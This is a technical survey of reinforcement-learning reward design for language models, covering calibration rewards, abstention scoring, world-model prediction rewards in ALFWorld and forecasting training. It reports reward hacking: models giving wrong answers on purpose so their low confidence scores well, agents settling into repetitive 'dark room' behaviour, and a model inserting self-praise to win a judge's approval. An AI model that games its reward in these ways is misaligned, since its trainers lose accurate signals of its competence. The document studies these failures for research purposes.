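A correctness reward doesn't remove the problem if the calibration penalty is too heavy. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call the resulting behaviour confidence reward hacking, in which a model answers wrongly on purpose so that its low confidence is accurate. Suppose the Brier penalty has a weight k. An attempt with accurate confidence then earns, on average,

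p − kp(1 − p)

With k = 1 this is p², as before. With k = 2 it is 2p² − p, so a question that the model has a 30% chance of getting right earns 0.18 − 0.30 = −0.12. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0. The model should therefore answer wrongly on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below one half.

Tan and colleagues describe any reward of this type with two functions, f(q) for a right answer at confidence q and g(q) for a wrong one. They prove that a scheme never gives the model a reason to fail or to misreport exactly when three conditions hold:

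- For every q, f′(q)/(q − 1) equals g′(q)/q. This makes the true probability a best choice of q.
- That shared ratio is never positive, so greater confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises it for a wrong one.
- At a confidence of 0, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

If the ratio is always negative, reporting the true probability is the only best choice. When a model reports accurately, a small increase in p raises its expected reward at a rate of f − g. The second condition makes this difference grow with confidence, so if it isn't negative at zero confidence, it isn't negative anywhere. A heavy penalty breaks the third condition. With a Brier weight of k, a right answer at zero confidence earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so k can't be more than 1.

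The team then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with many such rewards. The second column of the table gives the expected reward for an attempt with p = 0.3 and accurate confidence. For comparison, a deliberate error earns 0 under each scheme. The other columns give accuracy after training on versions of HotpotQA with paragraphs removed and on two sets of mathematics problems.

| Reward | Attempt at p = 0.3 | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
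|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.30 | 63% | 21% | 53% | 32% |
| Correctness minus Brier | 0.09 | 63% | 20% | 51% | 31% |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | −0.12 | 53% | 10% | 0% | 32% |
| Correctness minus log penalty | −0.31 | 20% | 2% | 0% | 27% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.05 | 61% | 19% | 33% | 32% |

The doubled Brier penalty cut accuracy by about a sixth on the easy HotpotQA questions and by more than half on the hard ones, as one would expect if the model gives up when it is unlikely to be right. Some outputs were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The same reward destroyed accuracy on DeepMath but did not visibly reduce it on BigMath, even on problems that the model usually gets wrong. The theory explains when giving up earns more reward, but not whether the model will learn to do so in training. Damani and colleagues saw similarly uneven effects with the logarithmic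 penalty, which reduced accuracy to zero in a toy guessing game but left it at 59.5% on HotpotQA.

The logarithmic penalty is simple to fix. Tan and colleagues limited its weight to about 0.19, which makes the scheme safe for confidences above roughly 0.5%. With this limit, accuracy matched that of the correctness-only reward. Keeping stated confidence away from 0 and 1 rules out the lower confidences, where the scheme is still unsafe.

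Tan and colleagues give too little attention to the last row of the table. The hybrid meets all three conditions, but accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems fell from 53% to 33%. The hybrid gives the model no reason to fail, but it also gives very little reward for trying when success is unlikely, which may explain the drop. At p = 0.1 an attempt earns about 0.005, compared with 0.01 under RLCR and 0.1 under the correctness-only reward.

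### Choosing which way to err

Even among schemes that meet the conditions, some punish overconfidence more than underconfidence. This doesn't matter to a model that knows its chances exactly, but real models don't. Tan and colleagues measure the expected loss from stating the wrong probability and arrange schemes along a range from overconfident to underconfident. Take a model with a 60% chance of being right that misses by 0.2 in either direction:

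| Reward | Loss from stating 0.8 | Loss from stating 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| "Overconfidence-4" | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.077 | 0.038 |

Models generally followed this order in training. Those trained with the correctness-only reward were the most overconfident, and this bias shrank towards the underconfident end of the range. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many outputs broke the required format and so counted as wrong. A developer who most wants to avoid false assurance could choose a scheme like the hybrid, but the DeepMath result suggests checking accuracy carefully.

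### Rewards built on abstention thresholds

An older way to discourage guessing is to penalize wrong answers and give 0 for abstaining. The penalty follows the same formula as the one Ge and colleagues use for a wrong trusted forecast. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −t/(1 − t), answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above t.

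Kalai and colleagues propose this scoring for evaluation and recommend stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust to it. They tested four leading models of late 2025 on SimpleQA. The models abstained more often when the stated penalty was higher, but not often enough. With a penalty of 3 or 9 (thresholds of 75% and 90%), all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. The scoring applies only to the final response, and Kalai and colleagues don't train on it.

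In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried training a model on a scoring rule stated in its prompt, with a random threshold for each mathematics problem. The training failed because the model hardly changed how often it abstained when the threshold changed, and it declined too many questions even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

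In their second attempt, the model stated a confidence q instead, and a program counted this as answering if q was at least a threshold t. They rescaled the rewards to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining, then averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. For a right answer, the thresholds below q contribute q and those above it contribute q − q², for a total of 2q − q². For a wrong answer, the total is −q + (q − q²) = −q². These are exactly the RLCR rewards.

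Two different starting points thus lead to the same formula. Tan and colleagues prove more generally that every scheme that meets their three conditions is a weighted average of threshold rewards, plus fixed amounts for right and wrong answers. The amount for right answers is at least as large as the amount for wrong ones. Choosing a scheme therefore means deciding which thresholds matter most. The designer of a medical tool, for example, might give more weight to high thresholds.

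Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with this averaged reward. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American competition for school students, a smoothed version of calibration error was 0.032, compared with 0.223 after training on correctness alone. Accuracy was 75.5%, compared with 70.5%. The model then answered SimpleQA without further training. Its error there was 0.459, down from 0.821 before training, and Wu and colleagues point out that this is close to the 0.451 of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the small model got only 5.8% of the questions right, so an error of 0.459 means its stated confidence still averaged roughly 50%. It was far from calibrated, although its confidence was usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

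Rewarding abstention seems to teach a model less about probabilities. A fixed reward for abstaining only trains it to judge whether its chance of being right is above or below one threshold. Damani and colleagues gave half a point for "I don't know" and found a calibration error of 0.31 on HotpotQA, though to measure the model's confidence they had to tell it never to abstain.

### Agents that use tools

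All these models answer in one go. An agent that searches the web or runs code gets more evidence before answering, but *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that whether this improves calibration depends on the tool. The paper compared a 3-billion-parameter model without tools, with tools, and after reinforcement learning to use them, using only questions that all three versions got wrong. On questions from Google searches, average confidence in these wrong answers rose from 0.88 without search to 0.95 after training with it. On a set of mathematics problems, it fell from 0.97 without code to 0.89 after training with code.

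Xuan and colleagues attribute this to differences in the tools' feedback. Faulty code often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, relevant or not. An agent may then be confident just because it has searched.

They next trained search agents with the RLCR reward, adding the confidence as a field in the final response. The reward doesn't score any forecast about an individual search. Calibration error on the Google questions fell from 0.528 to 0.091 for the 3-billion-parameter agent, but accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%. The accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter agent fell from 45.7% to 28.5%. A 7-billion-parameter agent became more accurate on these questions, but its accuracy fell from 40.7% to 24.4% on a harder, unfamiliar set. The low calibration errors are misleading because an agent that gives up and states a confidence of 0 is perfectly calibrated.

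This is a problem for the theory, because RLCR meets all of Tan and colleagues' conditions. Xuan and colleagues blame the lack of a gap between right and wrong answers, which both earn 0 at zero confidence. The agents' initial overconfidence may also contribute, since the proofs compare a deliberate error with an attempt at accurate confidence. An attempt with probability p of being right and stated confidence q earns 2pq − q² on average, which is negative whenever q is more than twice p. An agent that has a 30% chance of being right but claims 95% confidence expects −0.33, so it does better by giving up and earning 0. Training may teach it to give up before it learns to keep trying and lower its confidence. Overconfidence can't be the full explanation, because Damani and colleagues' model also started out very overconfident and its accuracy didn't collapse.

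Reducing the Brier weight to one third fixes both problems. The same overconfident attempt then earns about 0.09, and a right answer always earns at least two thirds. The 3-billion-parameter agent reached 44.5% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.307. Xuan and colleagues' own reward widens the gap further:

right answer: 1 + β₁[1 − (1 − q)²]

wrong answer: −β₂q²

This gave 45.5% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.303. If β₁ and β₂ are equal, the best confidence to state is still p. If they differ, it becomes β₁p / [β₁p + β₂(1 − p)], so doubling β₂ alone would lead an agent with a 60% chance of being right to state 43%. The same reward cut calibration error for agents that run code from 0.151 to 0.057 on a standard mathematics set, but only from 0.687 to 0.519 on the harder 2025 AIME. Protecting accuracy seems to leave considerable overconfidence, at least in models this small.

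### Confidence in the steps and in the reasoning

Wu and colleagues had their model divide its final solution into steps and attach a confidence to each, because a single number for the whole answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. They had no labels for the steps, so they combined the step confidences into one number and scored that against the final answer.

Multiplying the stated probabilities of ten steps at 80% each gives 11%, which is a good forecast for a solution that is probably wrong, even though every step looks fairly safe. If the lowest step probability is used instead, the model has to mark at least one step at 11% to get the same score. On a set of very hard problems, with GPT-5 judging the steps, calibration error was 0.456 before training, 0.311 with the product and 0.258 with the lowest probability.

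Wu and colleagues chose not to score the reasoning before the solution. A sentence there may correctly point out an earlier mistake, and it is then unclear whether high confidence should mean that the sentence is correct or that the model is likely to solve the problem. They found the same ambiguity in the critic, the network that estimates future reward during training. Its estimate was very well calibrated at the end of an answer. In the middle of the reasoning, the estimate fell when the model noticed a contradiction, not when it made the mistake that caused the contradiction.

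Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, try to bring the reasoning in by asking for two numbers. One is the model's confidence in its answer, a, and the other is its confidence that its reasoning was sound, r. Both go in marked fields in the final response, so this reward doesn't read the free reasoning either. It starts with the RLCR reward and subtracts a penalty:

0.4(a − r)² if the answer is right

0.15r² if the answer is wrong

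Qwen2.5-7B, trained on mathematics with this reward, reached 56.5% accuracy, compared with 54.8% for RLCR and 56.9% for the correctness-only reward. Its calibration error was 0.18, compared with 0.22 for RLCR. On unfamiliar tasks, its calibration error was 0.16, compared with 0.20 for RLCR.

Because of the extra penalty, a model no longer does best by stating its true probability of being right as its answer confidence. A model with a 60% chance of being right does best by stating about 57% for the answer and 46% for the reasoning. Lowering stated confidence helps overconfident models, and this may account for part of the gain. A control experiment by Lee and Lee fits this explanation. When they randomly shuffled the trained model's confidences among the questions, calibration error on unfamiliar tasks rose only from 0.16 to 0.19, still slightly below RLCR's 0.20. Lee and Lee take the rise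 as evidence that the confidences track individual questions, but they do so only weakly, since a right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one just 54% of the time.

The reasoning confidence also measures the reasoning only indirectly, because the reward doesn't depend on whether an argument is sound. If a bad argument happens to reach the right answer, a model that is sure of the answer gets the most reward by stating equal confidence in the argument. Lee and Lee nevertheless report that the reasoning confidence became better calibrated and that right answers with faulty reasoning became rarer. Both findings rely on a judge model to assess the reasoning, and Lee and Lee acknowledge that its assessments can be wrong.

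## Rewarding predictions of what the environment will show next

When an agent predicts its next observation, a grader can check the prediction after every action. Two 2026 papers got opposite results from rewarding such predictions in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does chores in a simulated home, such as putting a knife on a side table. The agents in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* became better at the game. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026), the agents' predictions became almost perfect while their success rate fell to about 1%. The main difference seems to be whether the agent can choose what it has to predict.

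### Learning to predict before learning the task

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (RWML) trains a model to predict observations in a separate stage, before any training on the task. The model first plays 2,048 ALFWorld tasks three times each, and a program splits the games into about 21,000 examples, each containing the history so far, the agent's action and the observation that followed. In training, the model sees the history and the recorded action, reasons, and predicts the observation, without choosing any actions itself.

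The reward depends on the distance d between the embeddings, E, of the predicted and actual observations:

d = 1 − cos(E(predicted), E(actual))

reward = 1 if d < τ, otherwise 0

The distance is 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. In ALFWorld the threshold τ is 0.2. Generic descriptions would pass if the threshold were much higher, and predictions would need nearly the exact wording if it were much lower. GRPO then compares eight predictions of the same observation.

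This reward favours predictions that get the gist right. In one example, the trained model predicted that a countertop would hold a knife, a spoon, a bowl, a bottle and a fork. The real countertop had spoons, forks, butter knives and several bottles. The prediction was close, but the task was to find a knife, and ALFWorld treats knives and butter knives as different objects. To check for errors like this, the team asked human annotators, who weren't told which model had written each prediction, to accept only those that captured everything critical to the task. They accepted 11% of predictions before training and 67% after, compared with 17% and 76% by the reward's own standard.

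The team also removes most of the easy examples. They fine-tune a separate model on a tenth of the data and have it predict each remaining observation ten times. With the settings they chose, an example counts as easy if even one of the ten predictions comes within a distance of 0.1 of the actual observation. About 30% of the examples are easy, and they keep only one in ten of those for training.

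Without the filter, training lowered the model's success rate on ALFWorld tasks from 13.0% to 2.9%. The team attributes this to the recordings, in which 43% of the model's actions were invalid. The game's reply to an invalid action is presumably easy to predict, so a model could earn a lot of reward while learning little about the home. When a script played the games and made no invalid actions, leaving out the filter lowered success much less, from 26.5% to 22.0%.

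The table gives average success rates over three runs. In the second benchmark, τ²-bench, the agent handles customer-service problems by calling tools and talking to a simulated user. The starting model was Qwen2.5-7B for ALFWorld and Qwen3-8B for τ²-bench.

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Reward for correct format only | 15.1% | 32.2% |
| Imitating the recorded observations | 2.8% | 27.9% |
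| RWML | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| Task training only | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| Imitation, then task training | 80.4% | 40.3% |
| RWML, then task training | 87.9% | 43.7% |

RWML more than doubled success in ALFWorld without using any information about whether the agent completed a task. It also added 6.9 points to the result of ordinary task training. The format-only control used the same data and training budget but rewarded any well-formed output, so better formatting doesn't explain the gain. Exposure to the recordings doesn't explain it either, because supervised training on the same observations made the agent worse and had no lasting benefit in ALFWorld.

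Among other things, the model probably learned which commands work. After RWML, the share of invalid or unproductive actions in ALFWorld fell from 59% to 39%, and the share of invalid tool calls on τ²-bench fell from 25% to 9%. In a small trial on Terminal-Bench, a set of hard command-line tasks, tool-call errors fell from 42% to 32%, while success rose only from 3.1% to 5.6%.

The choice of grader mattered as much as the filter. When a large judge model replaced the embeddings and scored each prediction 0 or 1, ALFWorld success was 14.5%, barely above the starting point. When the judge could give partial credit, success fell to 3.6%. The judge was instructed to check whether each prediction included all the important information, but it gave full marks to one that predicted only that the next observation would describe the contents of countertop 1 or mention anything special about it. On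 τ²-bench, where the model being trained was stronger, using the judge caused no similar collapse but improved success little or not at all (31.3% with binary scores and 33.7% with partial credit).

Embeddings hardly change when a tool's structured output is missing a field, so RWML uses a measure of word overlap for tool responses. With embeddings alone, the τ²-bench result was 34.7% instead of 38.8%.

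### Paying for predictions during task training

Wang, an independent researcher, rewards predictions while the agent is learning the task itself. On every turn, the agent fills in a marked field that says where it will be, whether it will see any objects, and what state a container will be in. A program compares the field with the next observation and returns a score Φ between 0 and 1. The prediction reward for turn t is

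r_t = λ(Φ_t − Φ_{t−1})

where the weight λ is 0.1. The agent therefore earns reward for predicting better than it did on the previous turn.

Over a whole attempt, the intermediate scores cancel and leave λ(Φ_T − Φ_0), which is at most 0.1, so the added reward looks safely small next to the 10 earned for completing the chore. The design resembles potential-based shaping, a standard way of adding intermediate rewards that provably leaves the best behaviour unchanged. The proof doesn't apply here, though, because it assumes a score that is independent of the agent's policy, and Φ grades the agent's own predictions.

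With Qwen3-4B, success rose to 34.4% by training step 25, then declined to zero at step 85. At the end of training, success averaged 1.0%, compared with 49.5% for the same agent without the prediction reward. Prediction accuracy was close to 100%. Models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters collapsed in the same way, at steps 30 and 65. Wang had predicted that larger models would take longer to collapse, but the 8-billion-parameter model collapsed before the 4-billion-parameter one.

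### Why a smaller weight makes no difference

In GRPO, if attempt i has a total reward of R_i, and its group has mean R̄ and standard deviation σ, then the credit or blame for that attempt, called its advantage, is

A_i = (R_i − R̄) / (σ + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose four attempts at a task all fail, and their prediction scores, before multiplying by λ, come to 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6.

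| Prediction score | Reward, λ = 0.1 | Reward, λ = 0.01 | Advantage, either weight | Reward minus mean, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.16 | −0.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.002 | −0.39 | −0.01 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.006 | 1.16 | 0.03 |

With λ = 0.1, the mean is 0.03 and the sample standard deviation is 0.0258, so the attempt with the best predictions gets 0.03 / 0.0258 = 1.16. With λ = 0.01, the numerator and denominator both shrink tenfold, so the weight cancels and the result is still 1.16. In this case, the prediction reward determines the whole update, even though it was meant to have only a small effect.

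The effect nearly disappears when even one attempt in the group succeeds. If the attempt with a score of 0 had completed the chore, its reward of 10 would give it an advantage of 1.50, and the three failures would each get about −0.50 regardless of their predictions. But groups with no successes are common when a task is hard. In one of Wang's runs, they made up more than half of all groups even early in training.

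The experimental results match the algebra. Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the agent collapsed each time, with peak advantages of 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2. The weight cancels only while predictions account for most of the differences within a group. The agents also receive a small penalty for invalid actions, which would account for most of the differences if the weight were small enough.

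Those peaks are far above the 1.16 in the example because the software normalises single turns instead of whole attempts, pooling every turn from the four attempts, up to 200 values. An advantage can't exceed 1.5 in a group of four, but it can reach about 14 in a group of 200. The cap of 0.1 on the total doesn't limit the peaks, because the total isn't used in the calculation.

Scoring turns separately probably also explains why a reward for improvement led to constant, perfect accuracy, even though that earns no reward. A better prediction raises the current turn's reward. It also leaves less room for improvement on the next turn, but that lowers only the next turn's reward.

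Wang then removed the division by σ, so that each advantage was just the reward minus the mean, as in the last column of the table. The agent reached 51.6%. An agent trained without the division and without any prediction reward reached 52.6%. So the change made the prediction reward harmless, but the reward still didn't help. (Dropping the division can also reduce overconfidence about chance events.)

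Other remedies worked less well. Discarding every group in which all attempts failed gave 39.6%, and reducing λ to zero early in training, before the decline began, gave 40.1%. Nothing revived an agent that had already collapsed. When Wang removed the division from one such agent's training and continued for 50 more steps, the agent never completed a chore in testing. By then all its attempts were failing and its predictions were equally good, so it had almost nothing left to learn from.

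### The dark room

The paper's title refers to the puzzle of why animals don't find a dark, quiet room and stay there if, as some theories hold, their brains work to minimise surprise. A common answer is that an animal also expects to eat and move around, so starving in the dark would surprise it. A language-model agent in training has no such expectations. The outcome reward is supposed to keep it from just seeking predictable situations, but when every attempt in a group fails, that reward favours none of them.

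An ALFWorld agent can find its dark room by repeating an action that changes nothing, because it can then reliably predict that it will be in the same place with the same objects in view. Wang replayed 12 games with a collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent and a healthy one of the same size. The collapsed agent visited 1.25 locations per game instead of 4.6, and it repeated its previous action 93% of the time instead of 21%. It also made far fewer invalid moves (0.5% compared with 17.3%), so someone who monitored only formatting and valid commands would have thought it was the better agent.

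The process reinforces itself because an agent that sticks to familiar moves completes fewer chores, so more groups contain only failures, and predictions then determine more of the updates. In the two runs where Wang tracked the share of all-failure groups, it reached 100% at about the time the success rate fell to zero.

Wang tested whether the agent's control over the score mattered by replacing the score with random numbers of similar spread. Success fell to 23.4%, but the agent didn't get permanently stuck. Amplified noise therefore does serious damage, but a dark room also seems to require a score the agent can raise by changing its behaviour. Such a score doesn't always produce a dark room, since two other rewards the agent could influence didn't lead to a complete collapse.

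Wang suggests watching for three signs together: less varied output, predictions that are at least 95% accurate, and attempts that run almost to the step limit. This rule flagged all three later collapses on which Wang tested it, 13 to 73 steps ahead. It also flagged one of 11 runs that didn't collapse.

### How far the result extends

The gap between 1.0% and 49.5% is much too large to be noise, and a second run with a different random seed also ended at zero. Smaller differences are less reliable because most of the variants have only one run, and each progress check used 32 games, so a single check could easily be off by nearly nine points. In a final test on 140 games, the agents trained without the division scored 52.9% with the prediction reward and 57.9% without it, a difference too small to show which is better. All the main comparisons use Qwen3 models, about a quarter of the usual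 training budget and a single design of prediction field.

The collapse also occurred in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The prediction reward cut success from 60.4% to 1.0%, and removing the division brought it back to 59.4%. WebShop gives partial credit, so groups rarely fail outright. Wang attributes the collapse to task scores within a group being similar enough for the prediction reward to dominate anyway.

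Training methods that don't divide by a group's standard deviation avoided the collapse. One of them estimates future reward with a critic, as VAGEN does, which may partly explain why VAGEN's prediction reward was safe.

But RWML does divide by the standard deviation, so the division can't be the whole explanation. In RWML, all eight predictions in a group concern the same recorded action. The one with the highest score is the best prediction of that observation, so increasing its lead over the others does no harm. In Wang's agents, the credit covers everything the agent wrote on that turn, including the action, so training reinforces whatever action made the prediction come true.

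Fixed recordings only partly remove the attraction of predictable situations, because the choice of data can still favor them. RWML's failure without its filter looks like a milder version of the same problem.

Wang points to another difference, that RWML rewards the level of accuracy rather than its change since the previous turn. The published experiments can't separate the two explanations, because none of Wang's listed runs rewards plain next-observation accuracy during task training. Two runs rewarded the level of something else, recall of earlier facts and stated confidence. Neither run collapsed or beat the ordinary agent. Comparing absolute scores between the papers would mean little, since the models, step limits and training budgets all differ.

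### Rewarding surprise instead

Older research on curiosity does the opposite and rewards agents for prediction errors. The idea is that an agent predicts badly where it has something to learn, so rewarding errors should lead it to unexplored places. The classic failure is the "noisy TV", where an agent that finds a screen full of static may watch it forever because it can never predict the next frame.

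Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *What You Think Is What You See*, apply this idea to agents that see their surroundings as images. Their method, GLANCE, has the agent write what it expects to see next. A small network converts the model's internal representation of that prediction into a list of numbers, ŷ, in the format that an image encoder uses. The encoder then converts the real next image into a second list, y. After scaling both to length 1, the curiosity reward is

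r = β‖ŷ − y‖²

which is 0 if they agree. The weight β is 0.1 in most tasks. The same error also trains the small network and the agent's own image encoder, so situations that the agent has seen often should gradually stop paying.

Li and colleagues added this reward to VAGEN and raised its overall score from 0.81 to 0.86, with Sokoban improving from 0.79 to 0.85. The combined system rewards correct descriptions through VAGEN's judge, but its curiosity reward also gives credit for a mismatch between the prediction and the image. The two can coexist if the agent describes familiar scenes well and still seeks out unfamiliar ones, but the balance is delicate, and performance dropped when β was 0.5. The small network also often learned so fast that the curiosity reward vanished early, so they reset it to random weights whenever its error stops changing.

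The agent writes its own predictions, so it could in principle earn the curiosity reward by predicting badly instead of exploring. The judge's reward discourages this. Without the judge, GLANCE raised Sokoban success from 0.61 to 0.74 in one comparison, but only from 0.63 to 0.67 in another that used VAGEN's turn-by-turn credit assignment.

### Prediction as an auxiliary loss

A training system can also teach prediction without reward, by training the model to produce the correct contents of the prediction field, as in ordinary supervised learning. This is called an auxiliary loss because it is added to the main training objective. It applies only to the text of the prediction, so it gives the agent no credit for choosing a predictable action.

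Wang added such a loss, with a weight of 0.1, to ordinary GRPO with the division left in. On the first random seed, ALFWorld success rose from 49.5% to 69.3%. Wang then ran placebos to test whether the gain came from learning to predict. In one, the program shuffled the correct answers among turns, so the model learned to write a real observation from the wrong moment. In another, it filled the field with random words unrelated to the game.

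| 4-billion-parameter model | Seed 0 | Seed 42 | Seed 96 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO only | 49.5% | 39.1% | 51.6% | 46.7% |
| With true targets | 69.3% | 63.5% | 50.0% | 60.9% |
| With shuffled targets | 76.0% | 60.4% | 48.9% | 61.8% |
| With random words | 73.4% | 77.6% | 60.9% | 70.6% |

On the first seed, shuffled targets did better than true ones (76.0% against 69.3%). Over all three seeds, the two were practically equal, and random words did best. The gain therefore doesn't seem to come from learning how the environment behaves.

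Extra compute doesn't explain the improvement either. An agent that made twice as many passes over its data, with no extra targets, reached 48.9%. Adding random noise to the updates gave 43.2%. Even training on random words without the field's format gave 61.5%, so learning new text seems to help in itself.

Wang describes the extra loss as a regulariser, meaning something that keeps training from going in unhelpful directions, but it isn't clear how it does this. The loss may partly make up for a weakness in ordinary GRPO, because removing the division by σ, with no prediction training, gave 57.9% on the 140-game test, close to the 59.5% average with true targets. Nobody has combined the two changes to find out.

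Training with the loss was also less stable in a larger model. With true targets, two of three runs of the 8-billion-parameter model ended at zero, one of them after reaching 71.9%. The third run finished at 72.4%, and scored 85.0% on the longer test, where the ordinary agent scored 45.0%. A run with shuffled targets and a run with true targets at half the weight did not collapse.

This might mean that true targets are riskier than false ones at this size, perhaps because the model can learn them too well. But the difference could also be chance, since even if every run had a two-in-three chance of collapsing, both runs with false targets would avoid collapse one time in nine. In WebShop, results with true targets also varied by seed, with one run scoring 71.4% and the other 50.5%, compared with 60.4% for the ordinary agent.

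### What this means for other claims about learning to predict

The placebo result raises doubts about any method that adds a prediction loss and then credits the improvement to better knowledge of the environment. Wang raises these doubts about ECHO, a 2026 method that trains command-line agents this way. They also apply to the supervised forecast loss that Ge and colleagues use for their coding agent. A placebo in one game doesn't show that these gains are spurious, but shuffling the targets is an easy way to check.

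The case for RWML is stronger. People who didn't know which model they were grading found the RWML model's predictions much better, and imitating the same observations didn't produce the same gains. But the format-only control is weaker than it looks, because once a model formats every answer correctly, all the attempts in a group get the same score and GRPO barely updates the model. The control may therefore have changed the model much less than RWML did, despite the equal budget. A closer match to Wang's placebo would reward predictions for resembling an observation from a different turn.

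The two papers' results also conflict on which form of training works. With RWML, a reward helped and supervised training did damage, while Wang found the reverse. RWML's supervised stage was two full passes over long observations, with nothing else to anchor the model. Wang's supervised loss was a light addition to task training and covered only a short field. These differences probably matter more than whether the training uses a loss or a reward.

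*Qwen-AgentWorld* reports the broadest gains. Its team trained a 35-billion-parameter model to predict single observations from recorded interactions, without tool use, and then tested it as an agent with no further fine-tuning. The model gained 11.3 points on Claw-Eval and 9.7 on QwenClawBench, two benchmarks from a type of environment absent from the prediction data. As with RWML, the model couldn't choose what to predict. The team also deleted recorded screens on which nothing had changed, because these would teach the model to copy the previous screen regardless of the action.

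Most of the reward came from a judge model, and the model being trained learned to add praise for its own actions to its predictions, with phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". The team then based a tenth of the reward on programmatic checks and instructed the judge to grade predictable content by exact match. The improvement on unfamiliar tasks is encouraging, but it could come from learning how environments respond or from more practice at reasoning over long histories. Training on mismatched observations would help distinguish these explanations.

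One of Wang's experiments suggests that what an agent predicts can matter. It uses a synthetic puzzle with rooms, devices and hidden rules, small enough to calculate how much of the hidden state a prediction field captures. Wang trained 1.7-billion-parameter agents with a prediction reward and without dividing by σ. Success was 34.3% when the field captured 48% of the information about the state, but only 10.7% when it captured 90%, apparently because the fuller prediction was too hard for such a small model. An agent with no prediction reward also scored 10.7%, but its training did divide by σ, so part of the 23.6-point gain may come from the change in normalisation. The comparison between prediction fields is fairer because those agents all used the same normalisation, but each result comes from a single run.

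## Rewarding forecasts of events that resolve later

A model that forecasts elections or court rulings can't make its task easier the way Wang's agents did, because its actions don't affect the events. But the outcome may not be known for months, and each forecast is graded on a single outcome, which depends partly on luck.

Most researchers avoid waiting for events to resolve by training on events that have already happened, but after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training text ends. The model is given only news from before the event, then writes its reasoning and a probability. The outcome is already known, so the training program can reward the forecast immediately. *FutureWorld* (2026) instead uses questions that are still open and gives the reward when the events resolve.

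### Turning old news into questions

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) started with 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, and later added about 100,000 generated questions. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generate open-ended questions from news articles, because markets list too few questions for larger training runs and bad reasoning often leads to the right answer on a yes-or-no question.

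For each article, one language model writes up to three questions, each with background, a resolution date, rules for what counts as an answer, and a short answer from the article. One example is "Who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025?" A second model rejects questions that the article doesn't clearly answer and keeps the best of the rest. The first model wrote 745,000 questions from about 248,000 articles, and 52,183 of them passed all the filters.

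Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, write questions using only news from before a cutoff. A separate model then reads later news and decides whether the event happened. It never sees the forecasts, so a persuasive argument in one can't sway it. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses the same procedure. One of its questions is whether the Trump administration will announce an end to or suspension of its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 1, 2026. The forecaster gets news up to January 15, and the answer comes from later articles.

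### Keeping the answer out

The question itself can leak the answer. More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues had selected contained the answer, although the instructions forbade this. Rewriting or rejecting questions fixed about 90% of these cases, and a text search caught the rest. When the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 30,000 unfiltered questions, it became worse at forecasting, possibly because it had learned to look for the answer in the question.

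News searches can also reveal the outcome, because websites update old articles and search rankings reflect later events. Chandak and colleagues therefore search fixed monthly snapshots of the news and use only articles from at least a month before the event resolves.

A subtler leak comes from the choice of questions. Suppose a question asks whether something will happen by December, and a researcher collects resolved questions in June. The question can resolve to "yes" as soon as the event happens, but it usually can't resolve to "no" until December, so the collection will contain too many "yes" answers. Turtel and colleagues avoided this bias in their test set by using only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed.

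Finally, the model may remember the event. The cutoff of the Qwen3 models that Chandak and colleagues trained isn't public, so some training questions may have rewarded memory instead of forecasting, though their test events came after the models' release. Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve this. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that models told to do so still forecast differently from models that didn't know the outcome. The gap was largest for reasoning models, even though their reasoning looked the cleanest. It is safer to use only events from after the model's release, and *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this.

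### How much one outcome shows

If a model gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been exactly right, since three in ten such events shouldn't happen. This makes the reward noisy. Suppose the true chance is 70% and training compares a forecast of 70% with one of 60%. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.16, so the 70% forecast is better by 0.07. If it doesn't happen, the scores are 0.49 and 0.36, and the 60% forecast is better by 0.13. The average advantage of the correct forecast is

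0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01

Three times in ten, then, the comparison favours the wrong forecast, and by nearly twice as much as it otherwise favours the right one.

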